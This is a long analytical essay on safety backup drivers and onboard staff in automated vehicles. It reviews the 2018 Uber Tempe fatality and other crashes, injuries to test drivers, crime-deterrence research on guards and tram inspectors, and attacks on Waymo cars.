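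On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a Volvo SUV with one backup driver on board, had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's sensor data and a video of the driver. This account comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

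| Seconds before impact | Software | Backup driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", and expects her to stay still or move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
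| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and begins a one-second pause before any braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Ends the pause, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

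Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. It tracked her for more than four seconds, predicting her path wrongly and giving the driver no warning.

Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the pause, the software would check whether the hazard was real, and the backup driver was supposed to take over, but the car gave no alert when the pause began. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after the pause, the car would sound an alert and slow down gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

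An alert at the start of the pause would probably not have saved Herzberg. Test drivers in California needed an average of 0.83 seconds to take control after a disengagement. A driver that fast would have had less than 0.4 seconds left to brake, enough to slow the car by about 7 mph.

Braking immediately would have helped more. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began. If it had braked at the software's limit of 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit her at about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and under that limit the car would still have been going over 30 mph.

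### What an attentive driver could have done

When the software first detected Herzberg, the car was 107 metres away and still on a curve, so even an attentive driver might not have been looking at her part of the road. The curve ended 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was about 74 metres away and Herzberg was stepping into the lane beside it. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time.

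The figure of 1.9 seconds seems cautious. It is roughly the 3.9 seconds minus the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, but a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered in that time at its original speed. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². At that rate it needed about 22 metres to stop, so the driver had about 2.6 seconds to respond. A driver who pressed the pedal gradually would have had somewhat less time.

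An alert driver seems to need 2 to 3 seconds to respond to a subtle failure, so an attentive person might have stopped just in time or just too late. Even a driver who took three seconds would have hit Herzberg much more slowly, at about 27 mph instead of 39.

NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that visibility was much better than the dashcam video suggests. In the video, Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before impact. In a police test, an officer driving the same car could see a colleague with a bicycle from 194 metres away. That officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for, so the test shows only that the streetlights were bright enough for a driver to see a pedestrian at that distance.

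The driver's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On the same stretch of road in her previous lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no activity.

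The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the software because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers weakly and lacking measures against their complacency. Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing were also among the contributing factors it listed.

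The NTSB does not assign legal blame. Prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The NTSB calls the driver's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The timing fits complacency better than a gradual loss of attention, since the show started a few minutes before the car reached a public road. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, which may have convinced her that she would rarely be needed. But complacency doesn't fully explain why she broke a rule she knew about.

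### How Uber came to rely on one person

The driver's training had prepared her for almost exactly this situation. Uber's three-week course included closed-track exercises with motorised dummies, some of which represented pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. She had a clean disciplinary record, and Uber had given her an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative in the last quarter of 2017.

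Uber had a camera pointed at the driver throughout, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers who had broken Uber's rule on phone use. Uber retrained nine and fired the other nine. The true number of offenders may have been much higher. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash.

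She had started her training in a two-person crew, sitting in the passenger seat and logging events on a laptop. In autumn 2017, Uber removed the second person and gave the driver a tablet for logging. Uber said this let it put more test cars on the road. Other companies, including Cruise, kept two people in the car, according to Fortune (2019).

The NTSB argued that removing the second operator took away a safeguard and gave the remaining driver more to do, since using the tablet meant looking away from the road. The loss of the safeguard seems more important here, because the driver had not touched the tablet for 19 minutes. A colleague in the passenger seat would probably have noticed within a few minutes that the driver was watching a television show, even if neither had spotted Herzberg in time.

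Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, which didn't depend on anyone's attention, whenever Uber's software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, an independent British group, got broadly similar results on a test track.

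When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it went back to two people per car, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and removed the one-second pause. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. In the three minutes before the crash, seven of the driver's 23 glances had lasted at least three seconds, so a chime like this would probably have sounded several times before she reached Herzberg.

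### Las Vegas: the attendant who couldn't move the shuttle

On November 8, 2017, a self-driving shuttle in Las Vegas was carrying seven passengers and an attendant on its first day of public service. It had no steering wheel or pedals. A delivery truck ahead of it was reversing into an alley. The shuttle detected the truck from 45 metres away and slowed down. It had almost stopped, about 3 metres from the truck, when the attendant pressed an emergency stop button. The truck kept reversing. The attendant waved and hit the window with his palm, but the truck's front tire scraped the shuttle's bodywork 11 seconds after the shuttle stopped. No one was injured.

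The attendant noticed the truck early and had plenty of time to take over, but he did not have the controls at hand. According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle*, the handheld controller that could steer the shuttle and sound its horn was in a closed storage space at one end of the cabin.

The emergency stop was no help because the shuttle was already stopping. To avoid the crash, the attendant needed to reverse or get the truck driver's attention. Reversing might have been difficult even with the controller in his hand, since he would have had to check behind the shuttle first. Sounding the horn would have been simpler. The truck driver had seen the shuttle earlier and assumed it would stop at a reasonable distance. He was then watching a pedestrian on his other side, so he was more likely to hear a horn than to see someone waving.

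The attendant told investigators that he had thought about switching to manual control but had very little time, and that manual control wasn't meant for emergencies. This matched the policy of Keolis, the company that ran the shuttle. But when Keolis applied to import the vehicle, it had told federal regulators that its attendants would be able to take control if needed. Regulators who receive such an assurance should ask for a timed demonstration of an attendant taking control.

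The NTSB attributed the crash mainly to the truck driver and listed the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing cause. Keolis then told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it available. The manufacturer's control centre in France was technically able to drive the shuttle remotely, but never did because the delay on the link made this unsafe.

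### Mountain View: the driver who swerved

In October 2018 a Waymo test car was driving itself along El Camino Real in Mountain View when a car on its left moved abruptly towards its lane. The backup driver took over and steered into the lane on the right. A motorcyclist behind the Waymo had just moved into that lane to pass it, and the Waymo's rear bumper hit the motorcycle, injuring the rider.

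Waymo's chief executive wrote in *The very human challenge of safe driving* that the software would have avoided the crash. He said it had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle, and that in Waymo's simulation it slowed the vehicle and moved it over slightly within its lane. If he is right, the operator's takeover was harmful.

Waymo ran the simulation and had a stake in the result, because a human error does less damage to its reputation than a software error. The post also doesn't explain how the simulation modelled the other two road users. For example, the car on the left might have kept coming and hit a Waymo that had only slowed down.

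Still, Waymo's account is plausible because the car's sensors cover every direction at once, while a driver watching a car on the left can't also look behind on the right. Even if the simulation is wrong and the two cars would have collided, the driver may have made the outcome worse by colliding with a motorcycle instead.

After the Tempe crash, Uber similarly told the NTSB that its newer software would have begun to brake for Herzberg more than four seconds before the original impact. But the simulation used software from September 2018, six months after the crash, so it shows only that Uber had fixed this particular problem. Waymo's claim appears to be about the software the car was running at the time, which is more relevant to whether the backup driver should have stepped in.

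A swerve can also prevent a worse crash than the one it causes. In one of the earlier crashes in Uber's records, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the backup driver took over, steered away and hit a parked car. Hitting a parked car is usually much less dangerous than hitting an oncoming one. Whether this takeover was harmful depends on whether the software would have avoided the oncoming vehicle by itself.

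The Mountain View crash suggests that companies should train backup drivers to brake first and to change lanes only if they already know the next lane is clear. Hard braking can cause a rear-end crash, but the driver doesn't need to check a mirror first. In a two-person crew, the passenger could call out when a motorcycle is coming up behind.

Companies' crash counts can omit crashes caused by an operator taking over. Waymo accurately described this one as a "manual collision", because a person was steering. A count of crashes "in automated mode" could therefore leave it out, even though it would not have happened the same way without the automated test. The Standing General Order, under which a crash like this would count, was not yet in force.

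### Tesla: crashes with an attendant aboard

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin crashed even with an attendant in the passenger seat. Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* cites an early 2026 estimate by the news site Electrek that the fleet had crashed once every 57,000 miles. That is about 14 crashes over roughly 800,000 paid miles. An attendant was probably on board for most of those miles, because Tesla began offering rides without one only in January 2026.

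The estimate shows that attendants did not prevent every crash, but not whether they were useful, because a crash count leaves out the crashes they prevented. Without pedals in easy reach, even a fully alert attendant could do little about a sudden hazard. No attendant could have prevented the crashes in which another driver ran into a stationary Tesla.

Crashes in which a remote operator was helping or driving the car should be counted separately. If a remote driver steers a car into a fence, the crash is weak evidence of how well the software drives, though the software may have needed help in the first place. The attendant's task is also different, because they are now supervising another person. That person may have a poor view of the car's surroundings, and the attendant may wrongly assume they can see the fence.

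An investigator judging the attendants would need to know who was driving in each crash, whether the Tesla was moving, when the hazard became visible, and whether the attendant tried to stop the car. Better controls or lower speeds are needed if the attendant pressed the button too late, but if the attendant never reacted, the problem is more likely to be attention or trust.

### Why the comparison with human drivers misleads

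Electrek also found that Tesla's robotaxis crashed nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do, according to Tech Brew. That implies a human rate of about one crash every 220,000 miles.

The main problem is that the two rates probably include different kinds of crashes. Robotaxi companies must report minor scrapes, while human drivers often don't report theirs to anyone. IIHS also points out that automated cars carry expensive sensors, so a light bump can cause enough damage to cross a threshold that an ordinary car would not reach.

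IIHS researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records from the federal data, along with reports in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash occurred. They judged only 22% of the remaining crashes serious enough to report to the police.

If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, about three would be serious enough to report, or roughly one every 270,000 miles. The human drivers in the IIHS study had one every 246,000 miles, so this rough correction removes the large gap.

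This doesn't show that Tesla's robotaxis were as safe as human drivers. The 22% comes from other companies' cars, and the human rate comes from the cities where Waymo operated. With only three crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth of the human rate to nearly three times it. Even the original estimate, based on 14 crashes, is compatible with anything from one crash every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000.

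The mileage and the crash count may also cover different trips. Robotaxis sometimes drive without a paying rider, for example on the way to pick someone up. If the 14 crashes include any from such driving but the 800,000 miles exclude those trips, the estimated crash rate is too high.

Tesla's more recent figures look much better but have similar problems. According to Tesla Mag, the company counted no injuries in its first 3.1 million miles without staff on board. By the rule of three, this would suggest fewer than about one injury crash per million miles. But Tesla supplied the figures, and a record of no injuries can't be compared with a count that includes scrapes, because many crashes cause no injury.

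Comparing supervised Teslas with human drivers measures the combined effect of the software, the attendant and the remote operators, so neither figure shows what the attendants contributed.

### Injuries to test drivers

Backup drivers can get hurt even when the car doesn't crash. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* reports that the news site TechCrunch found at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. TechCrunch obtained the data from injury records that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency, collects from employers.

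Most of the injuries were the kind people get when a car stops or turns unexpectedly. Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* lists sprains, back pain and whiplash. Some were serious. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes a driver in Phoenix who couldn't work for more than 150 days after the car braked for no apparent reason. The driver worked for Transdev, a contractor that employs test drivers for Waymo and reported 11 injuries in 2025.

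The job may make these injuries more likely. A person driving by hand knows when the car is about to brake and can brace for it, but a backup driver often doesn't. Backup drivers also keep their hands near a wheel that can turn by itself. In one case SlashGear describes, the steering wheel caught a driver's wrist.

Hard braking is partly the opposite of the problem in Tempe, where Uber had made its software hesitate to avoid false alarms and the car failed to brake for a real person. Zoox's test drivers complained of cars that brake hard when the software wrongly detects an obstacle. They told TechCrunch that this was still happening in July 2026, SlashGear reports. For any given quality of sensors and software, making cars quicker to brake usually causes more false alarms, which test drivers are the first to feel.

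Uber's experience suggests that the trade-off needn't be severe. The company told the NTSB that its cars did not brake hard for false alarms any more often after it removed the one-second pause. But by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

An assessment of backup drivers should include these injuries, since crash counts leave them out. Suppose the two companies' backup drivers supervised 10 million miles in 2024 and 2025, a figure invented for illustration. The 24 injuries would then be 2.4 per million miles, while Waymo's drivers avoided or softened about 0.8 airbag-level crashes per million miles in 2019. This wouldn't mean that the drivers did more harm than good, because a sprained neck is usually much less serious than the injuries an airbag-level crash might cause. But supervision would still be harming the drivers themselves.

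Removing the driver would prevent injuries to the driver, but not the hard braking. Passengers in a driverless taxi would still be exposed to it, and they may be less prepared and may not be wearing seat belts. Companies should instead treat each injury as evidence of a software fault, and check what the software identified as a hazard and whether a gentler stop would have been enough. They should also check whether drivers have started taking over early to avoid being thrown around, which would make the software look better than it is.

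### The takeovers that nobody investigates

These cases make human backups look unreliable, partly because investigators mostly study failures. When a backup driver brakes in time, there is usually no injury, no police report and no crash for the NTSB to investigate.

An NTSB official said the agency would not normally investigate a collision as minor as the one in Las Vegas, but did so because the shuttle was highly automated, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NTSB Releases Results of Investigation Into Collision* (2019). The incident would not have drawn this attention if the attendant had picked up the controller and sounded the horn in time.

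The Tempe investigation documented a successful takeover by the same driver about 19 minutes before the crash. The software alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. This was a routine takeover with a warning, so it is weak evidence of how she would have handled a failure without one. The takeover is on record only because investigators reviewed the drive after she failed to see Herzberg.

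Before the crash, Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Backup drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, which the software was poorly equipped to handle. The drivers probably prevented some collisions with these pedestrians by braking, but the NTSB report doesn't include a count of these takeovers.

The drivers' success rate depends on how often they needed to step in for a pedestrian, which is the missing number. If that was once every 500 laps, they would have faced 100 such cases and missed one, the fatal crash, for a success rate of 99%. If it was only once every 5,000 laps, they would have faced 10 cases and missed one, for a success rate of 90%.

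Waymo's study of its 2019 test driving is a rare attempt to count successful takeovers by backup drivers. Regulators could collect more of this evidence. When they let Keolis import the Las Vegas shuttle, they required it to report crashes within 24 hours, along with near misses and difficult situations that the system couldn't handle. Under a similar rule for backup drivers, companies would report some of the successful takeovers, although they would still have to decide what counts as a near miss. Video from just before each incident would let outsiders check those decisions.

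## What research on guards, conductors and taxi drivers says about deterring crime

The other argument for keeping a person on board is that staff deter crime. Testing this requires evidence other than crash records. Transport unions make the argument most forcefully, mainly about buses. The strongest version is that offenders hold back because they expect a worker to see them and call for help, so a vehicle without a worker encourages crimes that its software can't stop.

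The Transport Workers Union's *Autonomous Buses Impacts on Employment and Public Safety* (2022) warns that without an operator, crime "will go unchecked", vulnerable passengers will have no protection from harassment, and buses will be open to hijacking. The union's president told Congress that operators report problems to the police and sometimes act as first responders (Samuelsen, *Written Statement of John Samuelsen*, 2022). The Amalgamated Transit Union (ATU), which also represents bus workers, calls them the community's eyes and ears in *Protecting the Public in a Developing Autonomous Vehicle Landscape* (2026).

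None of these documents cites research on crime. The unions also want to protect their members' jobs, though that doesn't make them wrong. Traffic21, a research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, has less at stake and also expects that buses and vans will still need skilled operators, partly to keep people on board safe.

Staff might protect the vehicle from vandals, its riders from attack, or its cargo from thieves, and evidence about one of these may not apply to the others. The unions mostly argue that staff protect riders. Even for trucks, the Teamsters union, which wants a licensed operator on board, based its argument to Congress on road safety and jobs, according to Axios' *CEO of self-driving truck company rejects Teamsters demand for human operators* (2025).

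### What a guardian has to do

In 1979 the criminologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed routine activity theory, which holds that a crime happens when someone willing to commit it meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is around. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of would-be offenders doesn't, for example because more homes are empty during the day.

On this theory, taking the driver out of a vehicle removes a guardian, but automation can also change the target. A robotaxi carries no cash, and a driverless truck doesn't have to park so a driver can sleep, which may give thieves fewer chances.

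A guardian can be an ordinary person who doesn't intend to guard anything. But to deter an offender, the guardian must be visible, and the offender must believe that the guardian will probably step in or report the crime. As an invented example, suppose a vandal thinks there is an 80% chance that the person in a car will notice him, a 50% chance that the person will then call the police, and a 20% chance that the police will then catch him. He would put his risk of being caught at 8%. If he were certain that the person would notice him, that risk would rise only to 10%, but if he thought the police were twice as likely to catch him after a call, it would rise to 16%. A person on board may therefore deter very little crime if nobody comes when they call.

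### Security guards at railway stations

The best experiment on staff presence took place at railway stations in south-west England. Ariel, Bland and Sutherland (2017), in *‘Lowering the threshold of effective deterrence’*, randomly assigned 21 stations to get extra patrols by guards and 20 to carry on as usual for six months. The guards wore uniforms but had no weapons or power of arrest. They were told to visit the places in each station where most crime had occurred, as often as possible, for 15 minutes at a time.

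Trackers recorded 2,834 visits to the chosen places in the first group of stations and 1,415 in the second. The average visit lasted about four minutes. Over the whole trial, a station in the first group got roughly nine hours of recorded patrol, and the difference between the two groups was less than four hours per station.

The researchers report that the patrols cut crimes reported by victims and witnesses by 16% across whole stations. Their adjusted averages suggest a smaller drop of about 9%, from 40.1 crimes per station without extra patrols to 36.3 with them. This difference narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.066) and is compatible with anything from 18% fewer crimes to 1% more.

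It is also odd that reported crime hardly differed between the groups at the places the guards visited, but was about 21% lower with extra patrols in the rest of the station. Ariel and colleagues suggest that offenders didn't know where the guards would go, so the whole station seemed risky. That is possible, but one would expect at least some effect where the guards stood.

The two groups also had different crime levels beforehand. In the same months of the previous year, the stations that later got extra patrols had averaged 47.7 reported crimes, and the others 25.7. Crime then rose in both groups, but by much less at the stations with extra patrols. The researchers adjusted for the earlier figures, but with only 41 stations, a few unusual ones could still have influenced the result.

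The evidence that guards help to catch offenders is stronger. At the chosen places, the police detected about two offences per station with extra patrols and about one without, after adjustment for the earlier figures. Most of that gap arose because average detections fell from 1.8 to 1.25 at the stations without extra patrols, while they rose only from 1.8 to 2.1 at the stations with them.

Every station in the trial had CCTV, so the experiment measured what guards add to cameras. That makes it especially relevant to automated vehicles, which already carry cameras. Guards seem to have reduced crime modestly, if at all.

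Before this trial, there was even less evidence on guards. Ariel and colleagues cite a review that found only three before-and-after studies, all in car parks. Two reported less vehicle theft, and the third, in Rotterdam, found no significant effect. Some of the car parks may have got new fences or publicity at the same time, so it is hard to attribute the drop in theft to the guards.

### Inspectors on Dutch trams

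A larger Dutch programme tested staff who rode in the vehicles. Trams had lost their conductors in the 1960s, and fare-dodging and vandalism had since increased. In the mid-1980s the government paid for about 1,200 young people, many of them previously unemployed, to check tickets, give information and keep order on trams and metros in Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague.

The results look impressive in the passenger surveys that van Andel (1988) reports in *Crime prevention that works*:

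| Share of passengers who | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Had been attacked or harassed in the past three months | 5% | 2% |
| Had seen someone attacked or harassed in that time | 11% | 3% |
| Sometimes felt unsafe | 27% | 24% |
| Sometimes avoided public transport because of this | 15% | 13% |

With around 900 people in each survey, the fall from 5% to 2% is probably too large to be due to chance. But there were no comparison cities without inspectors, so something else may have caused it. Passengers also answered the surveys at different times of year, the first in November and the second in September. On the other hand, some inspectors had already started work by the first survey, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

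A small but better-controlled study of vandalism compared two almost identical tram lines in Amsterdam. For three weeks, inspectors were on board one line's trams 29% of the time and never boarded the other's. Staff cleaned and repaired all the trams every night, and this work took about 15% longer for the trams without inspectors.

In Rotterdam, inspectors stayed in the metro stations all day. Graffiti fell by about 30% inside the stations but hardly changed on the outside walls. Over the same period, the number of broken windows at street-level tram and bus shelters doubled. Some vandals may have moved to places without staff, though the figures aren't enough to establish this.

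Every one of these trams already had a driver, which matters for the debate about backup drivers. Vandalism had grown despite the driver at the front, so the government added staff who walked through the vehicles. Van Andel notes that vandals usually act out of employees' sight. A quarter of the staff interviewed found damage at the end of a shift at least several times a week.

The inspectors' powers also mattered, but mainly for reducing fare-dodging. Inspectors in Amsterdam and Rotterdam could impose fines, while those in The Hague could only tell people to buy a ticket or get off, and fare-dodgers soon learned this. Yet passengers on The Hague's trams were among those who felt safety had improved most, probably because the inspectors there stayed on board for the whole route. This suggests an attendant without legal powers could still make a shared shuttle safer.

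The programme cost 49 million guilders a year. Van Andel credits it with saving 1.5 million in vandalism costs, about 3% of what it cost. Its main financial benefit was 12 to 14 million guilders in extra fares, which a robotaxi company wouldn't gain because its riders pay through an app. A company that put staff in every car just to prevent vandalism would recover the cost only if it faced much worse vandalism than the Dutch did.

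### When the worker is the target

A person on board can also be robbed or attacked. In 2010, the workplace homicide rate for American taxi drivers was 7.4 per 100,000, compared with 6.7 for police officers and 0.37 for all workers, according to Chaumont Menéndez, Amandus and colleagues (2014), in *Cities with camera-equipped taxicabs experience reduced taxicab driver homicide rates*. *Minimum Requirements for Taxicab Security Cameras* reports 32 homicides in the taxi sector in 2011 and describes research on taxi drivers' safety as incomplete and scattered. A reliable rate for nonfatal assaults on drivers is therefore hard to find.

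Taxi drivers can see the passenger, call for help and often drive to a police station, so according to the theory they should be quite good guardians. They still face a high risk because they work alone at night with strangers and cash. Backup drivers should be much safer because they don't carry fare money and the company knows who booked the ride. If they were killed at the same rate as taxi drivers, a company with 1,000 backup drivers could expect one to be killed about every 14 years.

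Evidence from buses also suggests that a worker's duties affect the risk of assault. Respondents to a National Academies survey named fare enforcement as a leading cause of assaults on bus operators, and fare disputes caused few assaults where operators had nothing to do with payment. Dutch tram drivers saw no change in aggression towards them after the inspectors arrived. At the English stations, staff in the group with extra patrols suffered slightly more assaults per passenger, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

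The unions' own evidence shows that an operator can't always prevent a hijacking. In March 2024 an armed man forced the driver of a Los Angeles bus to ignore traffic lights and oncoming vehicles, according to the driver's union, SMART-TD (2024). A hijacker might still trap the riders of a driverless bus, but would have no driver to threaten into driving dangerously.

In testimony to Congress, the union leader Greg Regan argued for protecting transit operators because attacks on them also endanger passengers, pedestrians and other road users. This is a good reason to protect them, and it also means that any count of the crimes a backup driver prevents should subtract the attacks that happen because the driver is there.

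### What cameras achieve without a guard

Research on taxis provides some evidence that a camera can protect the person in the vehicle. Chaumont Menéndez and colleagues compared 20 large American cities from 1996 to 2010. In seven of the cities, most taxis got security cameras during that period. In six others, taxis had partitions between driver and passenger, and in the remaining seven they had neither.

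The cities with cameras had 19 taxi-driver homicides before installing them and seven afterwards. All seven occurred in two cities where the dominant taxi company had chosen to install cameras, and none in the cities that required them by law. After adjustment for each city's overall homicide rate and the year, the taxi-driver homicide rate was 68% lower in cities with cameras than in cities with neither cameras nor partitions (95% confidence interval 33% to 85%). The rate was 22% lower in cities with partitions, but that difference could be due to chance.

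The 68% difference is large, but cities weren't assigned cameras at random. A city that installs them after a run of killings will probably see fewer killings even if the cameras have no effect. The data also describe whole cities, so they can't show whether a particular driver was safer with a camera.

Cameras have reduced crime much less in public places. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 40 years of research. Crime fell by an average of 13% across 76 studies, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* (2018). Cameras worked best in car parks, and Piza and colleagues recommend aiming them at vehicle and property crime. None of the four studies on public transport found a significant effect, but the reviewers thought this might be because there were so few studies, according to the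 College of Policing, which advises British police forces.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Video Surveillance of Public Places* reports that, in the same review, camera systems with active monitoring reduced crime and passive ones did not. A robotaxi company whose remote staff watch live video and can speak to people through the car would therefore probably deter more crime than one that only stores recordings.

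Cameras deter crime much more in taxis than in streets, possibly because a taxi camera takes a clear, close-range picture of a passenger who has chosen to get in. A robotaxi's cabin camera does the same, and the company usually has the rider's account details as well. Someone who slashes a tyre can cover their face and run away. Cameras should therefore protect the inside of a robotaxi better than the outside.

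### From a guard to a backup driver

A guard walks around and watches people, while a backup driver has to sit still and watch the road. Checking the mirror when two riders quarrel takes the driver's eyes off the road, so guarding the cabin well means supervising the software less well. ATU wants a single licensed driver on board who can take manual control, but the Dutch results come from people who had no driving to do. An onboard shuttle attendant's job is much closer to theirs.

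Backup drivers' lack of legal power is a smaller problem, since the English guards couldn't arrest anyone either. But the guards wore high-visibility uniforms, and police officers patrolled the same stations. A backup driver in ordinary clothes may look like any other motorist. The dangers taxi drivers face also give a company good reason to tell its backup drivers to stay in the car and call the police.

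A backup driver visible inside the vehicle probably deters some casual damage to it without having to look away from the road. This protection ends when the driver's shift does, so a parked fleet needs guards or well-monitored cameras whether or not its cars carry drivers during the day.

The benefit to riders depends on whether they share the vehicle with strangers. On a shared shuttle, a staff member could well prevent harassment, as the Dutch inspectors seem to have done. In a robotaxi, the rider is usually alone or with friends, so there is no stranger on board to deter, and the danger comes mainly from people outside. None of these studies measured cargo theft from trucks. The closest are the car-park studies, which looked at guarding parked vehicles rather than moving ones.

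Staffing only some vehicles works best when offenders can't tell where the staff are. A company might hope to get most of the deterrence this way, since the English guards were at each station for a few minutes a day and the Amsterdam inspectors were on their line less than a third of the time. But in The Hague, fare-dodgers could see inspectors on a tram and wait for the next one. An empty driver's seat is as easy to see, so partial staffing might just shift vandalism to the unstaffed cars.

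Patrols at depots and busy pick-up points may be better value than a person in each robotaxi. Ariel and colleagues estimated that six months of extra patrols in their trial cost about $820 in total, at $10 an hour. At that wage, $820 would pay for one person in one robotaxi for about two weeks of full-time work.

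## Attacks on automated vehicles and their riders, with and without staff

Attacks on Waymo's early test vans suggest that a backup driver doesn't reliably deter attackers, since nearly all of the vans carried one. Police in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo did most of its testing, counted at least 21 attacks on the vans in 2017 and 2018, according to KTAR News' *Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area* (2019). Waymo told the station that only a handful of incidents had merited a report to the police.

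### With a backup driver on board

Some people attacked the vans themselves. The Independent reports that on October 24, 2018, a man came out of a park and slashed a tyre on a van stopped at an intersection. Others threw rocks. One Jeep ran vans off the road at least six times, according to NPR's *Why Phoenix Area Residents Are Attacking Waymo's Self-Driving Fleet* (2019).

Others threatened the person inside. One man brandished a piece of PVC pipe at a Waymo employee, and another waved a revolver at a van and its backup driver, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The Miami Herald's *Self-driving cars are under siege from gun-wielding, tire-slashing Arizonans, cops say* reports that the man with the revolver pleaded guilty to disorderly conduct and was on probation for a year.

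Ryan Randazzo, who covered the attacks for The Arizona Republic, told NPR that nearly all of them came from a general dislike of the testing. The gunman mentioned Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, and the Jeep's owners said a van had nearly hit their son. An employee inside gives people this angry little reason to spare a van. One of the Jeep's owners said she might have forced vans to pull over so she could yell at them, so having a person on board may even have given her a reason to stop one.

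This shows that a visible driver didn't stop some people from doing dangerous things. Backup drivers may still deter others, since there might have been 40 attacks without them.

The drivers were more useful once an attack had begun. Stern's *People Are Attacking Driverless Waymo Vehicles in Tempe, Too* describes police reports from 2018. On June 22, a man in another car followed a Waymo around Tempe, yelling and showing the backup driver a metal pipe, so she drove to a police substation. Two weeks later, a man jumped out and moved as if to throw a large rock through the window, and the van stopped by itself. The backup driver then pulled into a car park and called the police.

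Harassment can also lead to harmful takeovers by backup drivers. A Waymo representative told Chandler police that drivers were switching to manual mode because they worried about what a harasser in another car might do. A driver who takes the wheel while watching a hostile car could easily miss another hazard.

California's collision reports include attacks on staffed cars too. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot Cars Get Brunt of Human Rage in California Incidents* (2018) reports that two of the first six reports companies filed in 2018 described attacks on Cruise cars in San Francisco. On January 2, a shouting man ran across the street and threw himself against the back of a car that was in automated mode with a driver at the wheel. On January 28, a taxi driver got out and slapped the window of a car that a person was driving. Nobody was hurt in either case.

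Two out of six is a very small sample, and these reports don't cover every attack. Companies must file one when a collision causes damage, injury or death, according to *AVOID* (2023), a dataset of automated-vehicle incidents. They would therefore have to report a slap that scratches a window, but not someone pointing a gun at the driver.

### With no staff on board

The best-known attacks on driverless cars did much more damage. On the evening of February 10, 2024, about 10 to 15 people surrounded an empty Waymo in San Francisco's Chinatown, according to KTVU's *Waymo autonomous vehicle vandalized, set on fire in San Francisco*. Someone broke a window and threw a firework inside, setting the car on fire.

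A San Francisco crowd destroyed a Waymo robotaxi during Lunar New Year celebrations (Mollman, 2024, *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi*), but it is unclear what provoked the crowd. Future of Being Human's *Setting fire to self-driving cars won't help build a better future* says that the car had stopped at a street party and that, by some accounts, the crowd and fireworks had confused its navigation.

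On June 8, 2025, during protests against immigration raids, people in downtown Los Angeles slashed the tyres of several Waymos, painted slogans on them and set some on fire. Reports differ on how many burned. CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025) says five, Fortune (2025) says at least four, and Gitlin's *Protesters summon, burn Waymo robotaxis in Los Angeles after ICE raids* (2025) says vandals burned three of the five they damaged.

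Gitlin also reports that protesters had summoned the cars to the site, which would mean they chose Waymos deliberately. But according to Fortune (2025), a Waymo spokesman said that passengers had got out before the vandalism. This suggests that at least some of the cars were there on ordinary trips.

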